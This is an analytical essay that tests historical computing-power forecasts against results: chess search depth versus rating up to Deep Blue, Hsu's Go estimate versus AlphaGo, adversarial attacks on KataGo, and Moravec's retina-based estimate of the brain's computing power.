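Hyatt concluded from the table that the extra knowledge was worth three ply, because Lotech at 9 ply was about equal to Hitech at 6. Two ply is a better estimate, because Lotech at 9 ply beat Hitech at 6 ply by 9.5 to 6.5 but scored only 8.5 out of 16 against Hitech at 7 ply. If each extra ply takes six times the work, two ply are equivalent to a 36-fold increase in speed. A better evaluation function can therefore save a lot of hardware, though adding knowledge can also slow a program down.

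The experiment supports Berliner's claim that a gap in knowledge persists at greater search depth, but it gives much less support to his forecast about world champions. Hitech and Lotech played only each other, at no more than 9 ply, so the results do not show how well either program would play against a human when searching 14 ply.

### How the projections compare with Deep Blue

The machine that IBM built fell well short of the 1990 plan. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the version that beat Kasparov in 1997. It had 480 chess chips instead of the planned 1,000, and each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second instead of the planned three million or more. Together the chips could search about 1 to 1.2 billion positions a second, but the system could not keep them all busy and sustained only about 200 million.

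Even 200 million positions per second is higher than Deep Blue's average speed in the match. Campbell and colleagues report that this speed was typical in quiet positions, but that Deep Blue averaged about 100 million in positions with long forcing sequences. The average for all searches longer than a minute was 126 million, about an eighth of the projected billion, and the highest sustained speed was 330 million.

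Positions per second can also overstate the benefit of parallel processing, because the chips may search lines that a single processor would have skipped. Campbell and colleagues had only indirect evidence about the full machine, but it suggested an efficiency of about 8 per cent in tactical positions and 12 per cent in quiet ones. At that efficiency, the 480 chips did the useful work of roughly 40 to 60 chips.

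In three minutes, Deep Blue searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 ply, compared with the 14 or 15 in the projection. An eightfold loss of speed reduces depth by a little over one ply. The team also estimated that Deep Blue gave up about two ply of full-width search to follow forcing lines further, sometimes as deep as 40 ply. These two effects more than account for the difference. Deep Blue came close to Gillogly's limit of 13 ply with 480 specialised chips instead of 400,000 processors.

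The rating projection was less accurate than the depth projection. At 77 points per doubling, a machine with Deep Blue's actual speed of 126 million positions per second would have been rated about 3170. Regan's estimate, based on the quality of Deep Blue's moves, was 2850 ± 190, so the projection is 130 points above even the top of his range. The two scales differ slightly, because the projection starts from Deep Thought's US Chess Federation rating and Regan uses the FIDE scale. The projection implies a peak rating of 2900 for Kasparov, about 50 points above his FIDE peak of 2851. Subtracting 50 or even 100 points would still leave the projection above Regan's range.

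The same figures give a rough estimate of how much the extra speed raised the rating. From Deep Thought to Deep Blue, speed rose 168-fold, equivalent to 2.9 ply, and the rating rose by about 250 points. That is 87 points per ply, or 34 per doubling. With Regan's error range, the gain could be from about 20 to 150 points per ply. Part of the gain came from better chess knowledge, so speed alone probably contributed less. Simon and Schaeffer's later figure of 100 points per ply fits this result far better than Hsu's 200.

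A 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Regan describes, has a similar bend. Ratings rise almost in a straight line with search depth up to Deep Thought II, which searched 11 ply and was rated nearly 2700. Deep Blue, which searched 13 ply and was rated 2700 to 2750, is well below the line.

The match score adds little because there were only six games. Deep Blue scored 3.5 out of 6, which corresponds to a lead of 58 rating points, whereas the 500-point lead in the 1990 projection implied an expected score of 5.7. Two equally strong players would often finish 3.5–2.5.

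### Which errors cancelled

Hsu and colleagues correctly predicted that a successor to Deep Thought would beat Kasparov, although it took five years longer than they had hoped. They overestimated both the machine's speed and the gain from that speed, so their predicted rating of 3400 was too high. They were still right about the win because 3400 was 500 points more than the machine needed.

Better chess knowledge made up for some of the missing speed. The 1996 machine had 216 chips, searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, and lost to Kasparov 4–2. For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips and redesigned the evaluation function, expanding it from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Many of the new features dealt with problems the team saw in the 1996 games or in practice games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

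It is hard to measure how much these changes contributed. Regan's method rates the machine that lost in 1996 at 2915 ± 200, slightly above the one that won in 1997. Kasparov's rating was also nearly the same in both matches, at 2610 ± 235 and 2585 ± 260. Regan cautions that the method measures how accurate a player's moves are more than how difficult the problems they pose for the opponent are, so it could miss an improvement in posing problems. Chance may also explain why Kasparov won one match and lost the other.

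Berliner had ruled out a champion only if the level of knowledge stayed the same, so Deep Blue's victory does not refute his forecast. Nobody tested the forecast under that condition by running Deep Thought's evaluation function at Deep Blue's speed. Regan judges that Deep Blue fell between the two projections.

### Diminishing returns at greater depth

In 1985 Newborn tried another way to study deeper search, without playing thousands of games. He had Belle analyse 447 positions to 11 ply and recorded how often its preferred move changed with each additional ply. He assumed that a new move was usually better than the old one, so if the move rarely changed, further search would have little value. His results closely matched those of Thompson's self-play experiments.

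In 1997, Hyatt and Newborn repeated the test with Hyatt's program Crafty on 347 positions, searching to 14 ply. Crafty chose a new move about 15 to 17 per cent of the time at each ply from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a similar rate of about 15 per cent for his own program, DarkThought, at up to 16 ply. Deeper search therefore kept changing the programs' choices, but these results do not measure how much stronger the programs became, since some new moves may have been no better than the ones they replaced.

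Also in 1997, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, noted that a chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent still scored about 80 per cent, but in Othello and checkers the advantage fell as both sides searched deeper. Junghanns and colleagues argued that chess has diminishing returns too, but that two things hide them in self-play: chess programs make many errors, and games between two versions of the same program are unusually long, which gives the deeper version more chances to profit from a mistake. Heinz doubted that their evidence would pass a strict statistical test.

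He therefore ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the time. It played 14,650 games against itself, with 1,050 to 3,000 games in each match:

| Depths (ply) | Wins for deeper version | Draws | Losses | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
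| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

Fritz gained 415 points between 8 and 12 ply, about half of the 800 that Hsu and colleagues had assumed for four ply at even greater depth. Heinz concluded with 95 per cent confidence that returns diminished, but he could not say exactly how fast. In *Self-Play*, Haworth recalculated the statistics and found stronger support for diminishing returns than Heinz had in his first analysis.

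The deeper version's losses stayed at around 11 per cent, but more and more of its wins turned into draws. Regan describes how draws limit ratings. Suppose a strong program can draw half its games against any opponent and loses the rest. It scores 25 per cent, so no opponent can earn a rating more than 191 points higher by playing it. If the program can draw only a tenth of its games, the limit is about 510 points. Nobody knows the right fraction for chess, but ratings cannot keep rising linearly with depth forever.

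Heinz's figures apply to one program, not to chess programs in general. Guid and Bratko (2007) studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games with the programs Crafty, Rybka and Shredder. They found that the pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search depended on the quality of the evaluation function and on how good the position was for one side. To a lesser extent, it also depended on the phase of the game and the number of pieces left. Improving a program's chess knowledge can therefore change how much it gains from searching one ply deeper.

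The work needed to search another ply also varies between programs. Heinz left Fritz's pruning and extensions switched on, so the usual factor of six per ply may not apply. The last gain of 84 points would amount to about 33 per doubling of speed if another ply took six times the work, but 84 if it took only twice the work. Estimating hardware requirements therefore takes the program's own branching factor or, better, a direct measurement of rating against speed.

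In tests of the later program Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 rating points, but doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added only 79. Extrapolating from the gain on a slow machine would therefore have greatly overestimated the benefit of a fast one.

### Why self-play can overstate gains against humans

All these self-play results measure how much a program improves against itself. Berliner's matches also show whether the gain carries over to a different opponent. In five matches between versions of Lotech one ply apart, the deeper version scored 68 points out of 80, a gain of about 300 rating points per ply. Against Hitech, the extra ply were worth much less. Lotech at 5 ply tied with Hitech at 4, and Lotech at 9 ply was about equal to Hitech at 7, so Lotech needed four more ply to match three more ply of Hitech.

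When Hitech played itself with a one-ply difference in search depth, the extra ply was worth about 235 points. Three ply would be worth about 700 points, so each of Lotech's four ply was worth around 175 against Hitech. This estimate is rough because it rests on two matches of 16 games, and it may still be too high because it relies on Hitech's results against itself. Even so, it is little more than half of Lotech's gain per ply in self-play.

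A likely reason is that two versions of the same program use the same evaluation function. The deeper version examines nearly everything its opponent does and a little more, so it wins many games on that small advantage. If the evaluation function undervalues an attack on the king, both versions make the same mistake and neither is likely to exploit it. A human who understands such attacks can keep winning with them even after the program searches one ply deeper.

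Human opponents can also look for these mistakes deliberately, as Levy did against Cray Blitz. By the summer of 1990, Deep Thought had scored 50 per cent in ten tournament games against grandmasters and 86 per cent in 14 games against international masters. But a faster version, searching more than two million positions a second, had lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov in October 1989. In *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu describes Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches. In self-play between fixed versions of a program, neither side adapts to the other.

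Humans can also search much deeper than a program in the few lines that matter. Deep Thought lost to the international master Mike Valvo in a correspondence match, where players have far more time for each move. Campbell and colleagues concluded that Valvo had searched significantly deeper than their machine. This loss was one reason they chose a highly selective search for Deep Blue, even though it made the search about two ply shallower in every other line. By the Belle figures, those two ply were worth more than 400 points.

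## Carrying the chess estimate over to Go

Ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Feng-hsiung Hsu forecast in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that the same approach could produce a world-champion Go machine within another ten years. The article works through the whole estimate, from the size of the search tree to the number of chips. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in March 2016, within that period, but it used a different method and examined far fewer positions.

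In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Stones that the opponent cannot capture are "alive". Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2007 the best programs still lost to good human players.

### Hsu's calculation

A typical game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so Hsu estimated that an average position offers at least 200 choices, compared with about 38 in chess. He wanted the machine to search every line to 12 ply, as Deep Blue had, and wrote that one might expect this to take a million times Deep Blue's speed. If alpha-beta pruning works perfectly in both games, the work of a 12-ply search grows as the sixth power of the number of choices, so a factor of a million would require Go to have ten times as many choices as chess. With 200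 and 38 choices, the factor is (200/38)⁶, or about 21,000.

Hsu relied on null-move pruning, which Deep Blue had not used, to shrink the tree. When a position looks very good for the side to move, the program lets that side pass, so the opponent in effect moves twice in a row. It then searches the opponent's replies two or three ply less deeply than usual. If the position still looks good, a real move would presumably do at least as well, so the program drops the branch without a full search. For example, if a chess program has just won the opponent's queen and the opponent can't do any damage even with a free move, there is little point in looking further. The program can repeat the test inside the shallower search.

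In chess the null-move test sometimes fails because passing is illegal, and in some positions every legal move worsens the player's position. Go allows passing, so Hsu did not expect this problem in Go. He estimated that null-move and alpha-beta pruning together would cut the branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of choices. For Go that is 3.8, lower than the 6.2 that alpha-beta alone gives in chess. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then search 12 ply in Go.

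To judge a position reached in its search, a Go program has to work out which stones are alive before it can count territory, and that takes a separate search. Hsu estimated that this takes 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions for one group. More than ten groups may be in doubt at once, and the fate of each can affect its neighbours. In the worst case the numbers multiply, so ten groups would require searching 1,000,000¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰, positions.

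Hsu's solution was to store life-and-death results and reuse them. The program would keep a map of the points each result depended on, and the result would hold anywhere in the search tree as long as nothing relevant had changed at those points. In chess, this technique had shrunk the tree by a factor of three or four but slowed the program by the same factor. Fights in Go usually occupy a small part of the board, so Hsu expected stored results to be useful far more often than in chess. He thought it conceivable that evaluating the whole board would then require searching no more positions than evaluating one group, which takes 1,000 to 1,000,000.

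The rest of the estimate concerns hardware. A single chip made with 2007 technology could be 100 times as fast as all of Deep Blue. Connecting 480 of these chips would give another factor of 100, and so would ten years of Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Multiplying Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second by 100 × 100 × 100 gives 200 trillion, which Hsu gave as "more than 100 trillion". His gut feeling was that one trillion would be enough with some optimization.

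### Which steps carry the result

The hardware gains combine to a millionfold speedup, and the most demanding evaluation takes as much computation as a million chess positions, so the 2017 machine would have been just fast enough. But the required speed is much less certain than these matching figures suggest. The table shows how many positions per second a Go machine would need to evaluate to choose a move in three minutes, for trees of different sizes.

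| Size of the tree | Positions to evaluate | Speed at 1,000 per evaluation | Speed at 1,000,000 per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ply, no pruning | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| 12 ply, alpha-beta at its best | 6 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| As large as Deep Blue's | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| 12 ply, alpha-beta and null-move | 8 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ |

Hsu's figure assumes a tree as large as Deep Blue's, although his own rule for null-move pruning gives a tree about 4,500 times smaller. The spare computing power would allow the program to search about six ply deeper, or to follow forcing lines further, as he also intended. If null-move pruning failed and only alpha-beta worked, the requirement could be about 1,800 times his machine's capacity.

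The estimate depends even more on reusing life-and-death results. If the program had to work out the fates of ten groups together, one evaluation might take 10⁶⁰ positions instead of 10⁶, and no hardware could make up the difference.

The hardware steps are fairly reliable by comparison. Getting a factor of 100 from 480 chips requires the machine to sustain about a fifth of its peak speed, as Deep Blue did. Getting the same factor from ten years of Moore's law requires a doubling every 18 months. A doubling every two years would give a factor of only 32.

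Hsu also assumed, without giving evidence, that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. Searching two ply deeper would take 14 times the work by his rule, or 200 times with alpha-beta alone. Deep Blue caught up with humans by searching about five ply deeper than de Groot's grandmasters, which made up for an evaluation function that Hsu considered no better than a middling amateur's judgement. A Go machine would also have to search deeply enough to make up for its own poor judgement, and the depth required can't be worked out from the chess figures.

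### Objections from Go programmers

Several Go programmers had already tried null-move pruning. In a mailing-list discussion, *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (Shriver, 2007), Erik van der Werf reported that it greatly shrank his program's search tree but consistently made the program play worse. Magnus Persson's program searched deeper with it but played no better. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, blamed the shallower search after the pass, which misses long-term threats that the evaluation function may not detect either. Hsu had dealt only with the problem that passing is illegal in chess.

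Another contributor, Eric Boesch, doubted that the technique would prune much in Go. It works only where one side has fallen a full move behind. Early in the game, an average move is worth more than two-thirds as much as the best one, so a side has to play about three average moves to fall that far behind. The technique would therefore prune few branches in the first six ply. Boesch also cited a Go program that Chrilly Donninger, a top chess programmer, had written with a successful Go programmer. By Boesch's rough calculation, it was about 600 Elo points behind the best programs on the small 9-by-9 board.

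The estimate for life and death met even stronger criticism. The Numenware blog post *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?* objected that determining whether a stone is alive is as hard as the original problem of choosing a move. It also argued that Hsu had underestimated how intricately local positions depend on their surroundings, so tracking which stored results were still valid would take a lot of time.

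Such proofs can be hard. A single black stone in the centre of an empty board can obviously live, but Boesch bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. He thought a glance or 100 random games might be enough to find the right answer in many such positions. If so, Hsu's million positions per group could be far too few for a proof but far more than necessary for a good guess.

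### Monte Carlo tree search

Many of Hsu's critics preferred a method based on random games. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto explain it in *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2014). To judge a position, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends and records who won. It repeats this many times and uses the share of wins as its evaluation, so it needs only the rules of the game.

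Monte Carlo tree search combines these random games, or playouts, with a growing tree of positions. The program repeats four steps:

1. It follows a path through the tree to a position at its edge.
2. It plays a random game from there.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position on the path.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

When choosing a path, the program balances moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried, so the tree grows deepest along promising lines. It then usually plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning percentage, because a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 playouts is a safer choice than one that won seven of ten.

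Hsu knew that the method worked on the 9-by-9 board, but he suspected it would not play a significant role in beating the best humans on the full board. In the mailing-list discussion, Don Dailey called it the most promising approach, because each doubling of speed had so far added a nearly constant number of rating points. Steve Uurtamo, who had helped with these measurements, replied that they covered only very weak play and that the pattern might not hold near the top. Dailey was right about the method, but a computer beat the best humans much sooner than the few decades he expected.

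Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto report that by 2014 the best programs equalled the best humans on the 9-by-9 board. On the full board, Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, which put it at the level of a very strong amateur. Progress had slowed after a rapid start around 2005. Huang and Müller, in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, list handling several fights at once among the well-known weaknesses of these programs. Hsu had identified the same difficulty with interacting groups.

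### How AlphaGo played

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and guided it with two neural networks. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a policy network on 28.4 million positions from strong amateurs' games. It predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. They improved a copy of it through games against earlier versions of itself, then used 30 million positions from its games to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position.

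During the search, each move a in position s has an average result so far, Q(s, a), a number of visits, N(s, a), and a probability from the policy network, P(s, a). The program follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where c increases with the total number of visits to the position. It therefore starts with moves a strong player would consider and tries others as the visits add up. At the end of the path, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout. One pass through the value network was almost as accurate as playouts that used the improved policy network, with 15,000 times less computation. It took the place of Hsu's life-and-death search.

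In October 2015 AlphaGo, running on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. Fan Hui won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. In March 2016 an improved version running on 48 of Google's own AI chips beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. A later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017.

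The hardware for the 2015 match was more than AlphaGo needed to equal Fan Hui. At five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo at 2890 on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, and Fan Hui at 2908. The match hardware had 22 times as many GPUs and raised AlphaGo's rating by 250 points, or about 56 points per doubling of GPUs. Crazy Stone, an older program, was rated 1929 on 32 CPUs, 961 points below the single-machine AlphaGo. That difference is almost four times the gain from the larger hardware, though Crazy Stone's computer had no GPUs.

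### Comparing AlphaGo with Hsu's estimate

Comparing the machines in operations as well as positions takes one more calculation. The value network applies about 3.9 million weights at each of the 361 points, so one pass requires

2 × 3.9 million × 361 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁹ FLOP.

AlphaGo used roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for these evaluations, at about 60,000 positions a second. The table's figures for the other two machines are based on 40,000 instructions per position, the upper limit Hsu gave for Deep Blue.

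| | Deep Blue | Hsu's Go machine | AlphaGo, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 480 chess chips | 480 custom chips | 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs |
| Positions per second | 200 million | 100 trillion | about 60,000 |
| Operations per position | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.8 billion |
| Operations per second | 8 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |

Hsu's estimate is 1.7 billion times too high in positions per second but only about 24,000 times too high in operations. Measured in operations, AlphaGo needed about 20 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, not a million times as much.

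Hsu was roughly right about the computation needed to judge a Go position. Evaluating 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions at 40,000 instructions each takes between 4 × 10⁷ and 4 × 10¹⁰ instructions, and the value network's 2.8 billion operations are within that range. His main error was assuming that the search would have to evaluate 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo needed only 60,000 because its policy network directed the search to a small number of good moves.

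Even the figure of 60,000 depends on what counts as a position. A CPU thread could play about 1,000 fast playouts a second, so with one thread on each CPU, the match hardware could play 1.2 million a second. If each playout passes through 200 positions, that makes 240 million positions a second, slightly more than Deep Blue examined. AlphaGo spent only about two microseconds on each of these moves, without using either network.

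AlphaGo's wins show that a better program needed much less computing power than Hsu had estimated for a brute-force machine. They do not show that his estimate was wrong, because AlphaGo was not a brute-force machine. Before AlphaGo, a Go programmer who signs as GCP had argued that Monte Carlo search was the brute force of chess adapted to Go, since the search trees have a similar shape and both methods gain from faster hardware. On that broad definition Hsu's approach partly succeeded, but he had explicitly discounted Monte Carlo methods. His estimate also left out training, which for AlphaGo's networks took about four weeks on 50 GPUs.

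### How the forecast dates turned out

Hsu's ten years would have ended in October 2017, 19 months after the match with Lee. Coulom's forecast was more recent but less accurate. In 2014 he told *Wired* that a computer might need another ten years to win without a handicap, and AlphaGo did so the following year. Around 2004, Schaeffer thought a computer would not do this in his lifetime, but by 2014 he found it plausible that one would soon.

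Coulom and Schaeffer based their predictions on the progress of existing programs, which gave little sign that AlphaGo was coming. Hsu based his date on ten more years of hardware gains. AlphaGo's large networks also needed fast hardware, so his accuracy was not pure luck. But he expected the speed to go into a search that AlphaGo did not perform, so the accurate date does not support his figure of 100 trillion positions a second.

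Research on checkers led to a forecast in the opposite direction. In 1992 the world champion, Marion Tinsley, beat the program Chinook by four wins to two, with the other games drawn. Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) concluded in *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* that extra search eventually stops being worthwhile and that checkers was close to that point. They thought programs would have to overcome the problems of deep search before they could dominate checkers or chess. Chinook took the title in 1994 when Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six draws, so the match did not test this claim. In 1997 Deep Blue won at chess with a deep search and a much-improved evaluation function.

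In a 1996 survey of professional players of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of the time, predicted that a computer would beat a professional in 2015. He did not estimate the computing power this would take. Some of his colleagues answered that it would never happen. The program Ponanza beat an active professional in 2013 and the holder of the Meijin, one of the game's most prestigious titles, in 2017.

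### Strong programs that lose to weak play

AlphaGo equalled the best humans in the sense that it beat them in matches. A stricter standard would also require a program not to lose to tricks a human could easily counter, and several Go programs stronger than any human have failed it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that amateurs can easily beat this opponent.

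The opponent's main trick is to lead KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups. KataGo does not recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it. One of the paper's authors learned to do this without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

More search does not solve the problem. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits per move, where a visit is one pass down the search tree, but the attack can still beat it at 10 million visits, more than 150,000 times as many. An estimate based on match results therefore does not show how much computing power a program needs to avoid such losses, or whether more would help at all.

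In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them. KataGo's developers had already tried one of the defences, starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The program learned to beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits. Another opponent exploited an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot legally recapture. This opponent won 91 per cent of its games against that version at 512 visits.

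Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The new attacker used another variation of the ring, which was no harder for a human to counter than the first.

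For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The new program reached professional strength but still lost to the same trick. They suspect the cause is training by self-play, where both sides have the same blind spots.

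## Scaling up from a part of the brain

The chess and Go estimates each apply to one game. From the 1970s onwards, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked on a more general estimate of the computing power a machine would need to do everything a human brain does. He took a part of the nervous system whose job a computer program could already do, counted the program's operations, and multiplied by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. The best-known version starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

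### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs perform similar operations. It has about 100 million neurons and sends its results to the brain through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. Moravec therefore treated the retina's output as a million edge and motion detections per image, at ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work comes to

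1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The human brain has a volume of about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The figure of 100 instructions agrees fairly well with an older measurement. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) reported that a PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI research, needed at least 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-pixel image. The PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so the operation took roughly 160 instructions per pixel.

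Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of each group of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

He also estimated the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons). That is one megabyte per MIPS, a ratio he had found typical of computers, and he took the match as further support for his estimate. This support is weak because the ratio mainly reflects what computer buyers found convenient, and one byte per synapse was a rough assumption.

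### How much larger is the brain than the retina?

The scaling factor is less certain than the amount of computing needed to detect an edge. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he used the same figure for the retina but scaled it up by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. When he switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s, the estimate rose tenfold. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given a factor of only 1,000 and a total of 1 million MIPS.

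Measurements of the retina's volume also differ. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Its volume would then be less than 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be at least 30,000 times as large. Carlsmith cites the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. By those figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina and needs 4 million MIPS.

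Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked on neural modelling, objected to using volume. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), he argued that the retina is highly optimised, fairly uniform and has to be flat, whereas the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same space. He preferred to compare the number of neurons, which he put at 1,000 to 10,000 times higher in the brain than in the retina. Sandberg thought this showed that Moravec's estimate might be 10 to 100 times too small, but using his ratio would make the estimate 10 to 100 times smaller.

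Moravec replied that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same energy and materials. It should therefore maximise computation per unit of volume, and a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He agreed that the retina is not typical but thought that scaling up from it could give an estimate that was either too high or too low. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin, evolution may have packed more computation into it than into other tissue. But the rest of the brain does not have to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs.

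Some retina specialists Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina. Markus Meister told him that the retina is not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits and probably has a hundred types of cell. But the retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer feedback connections. Nobody has measured how much these differences matter for computing power, so Moravec's argument about evolution is a reason to scale by volume rather than neuron count, but it does not establish the factor of 100,000.

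### Chess as a check on the estimate

Moravec thought Deep Blue's win over Kasparov supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec considered it plausible that even Kasparov's brain was only 1/30 as efficient at chess as at the tasks it evolved for. If so, the close result of the match was consistent with his estimate.

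The ratio depends on the instruction count and search speed used. With Hsu's (1999) upper limit of 40,000 instructions per position, Deep Blue is equivalent to 8 million MIPS and Kasparov's efficiency is about 1/12. With Moravec's 16,000 instructions and Deep Blue's average speed in the match, 126 million positions a second, his efficiency is about 1/50.

Moravec got 1/30 by dividing one estimate by the other. He had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, so he would probably have found 1/12 or 1/50 just as plausible. To test the brain estimate, he would have needed to predict the efficiency before making the comparison. The table repeats his calculation with other ways of scaling up from a retina of 1,000 MIPS.

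| Basis for scaling | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain (million MIPS) | Efficiency at 16,000 instructions per position | Efficiency at 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Moravec's 1998 counts | 1,000 times | 1 | 320% | 800% |
| Volume, Sarpeshkar's retina | 4,000 times | 4 | 80% | 200% |
| Neurons, Moravec's 1980s estimate | 10,000 times | 10 | 32% | 80% |
| Volume, Moravec's 1998 estimate | 100,000 times | 100 | 3.2% | 8% |
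| Synapses, Carlsmith's upper figure | 1,000,000 times | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Someone who believed any of the last three brain estimates could have found the resulting efficiency plausible. Even an efficiency above 100 per cent, which looks impossible, would not refute a brain estimate, because it could mean that Deep Blue's program used more computation than a brain needs to find equally good moves.

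Moravec's own figures had implied a very different efficiency before the match. *Natural Language Processing (1996)*, a conference paper, reports that he put grandmaster chess at 10,000 MIPS and the human brain at 10 million, a ratio of 1/1,000. The chess figure is reasonable for Deep Thought, which at 750,000 positions a second was equivalent to about 12,000 MIPS. With the later brain estimate of 100 million MIPS, Deep Thought would imply an efficiency of about 1/8,000 for a grandmaster of its strength. Kasparov was only about 250 rating points stronger than such a grandmaster, yet his efficiency would be more than 250 times as high. Much of this difference comes from the diminishing returns of faster chess machines rather than from any difference between the two players' brains.

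Newer programs change the result again. The chess network BT4 would need about 130 million FLOP/s to choose a move in three minutes. If it plays at grandmaster level, and one FLOP counts as one instruction, a grandmaster's efficiency falls to less than one part in 700,000. In Go, the hardware AlphaGo used in its 2015 match against Fan Hui spent about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on its value network, more than Moravec's estimate for an entire brain. The single-machine version, which was about as strong as Fan Hui, had 1/22 as many graphics processors, so its value network would have used about 8 per cent of Moravec's estimate.

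### Why the brain may be inefficient at chess

Moravec had good reason to expect some inefficiency, because natural selection shaped the brain for tasks that mattered to survival. He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with movement, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands. Computers had overtaken people at the lowland tasks long before they could compete at those on the peaks.

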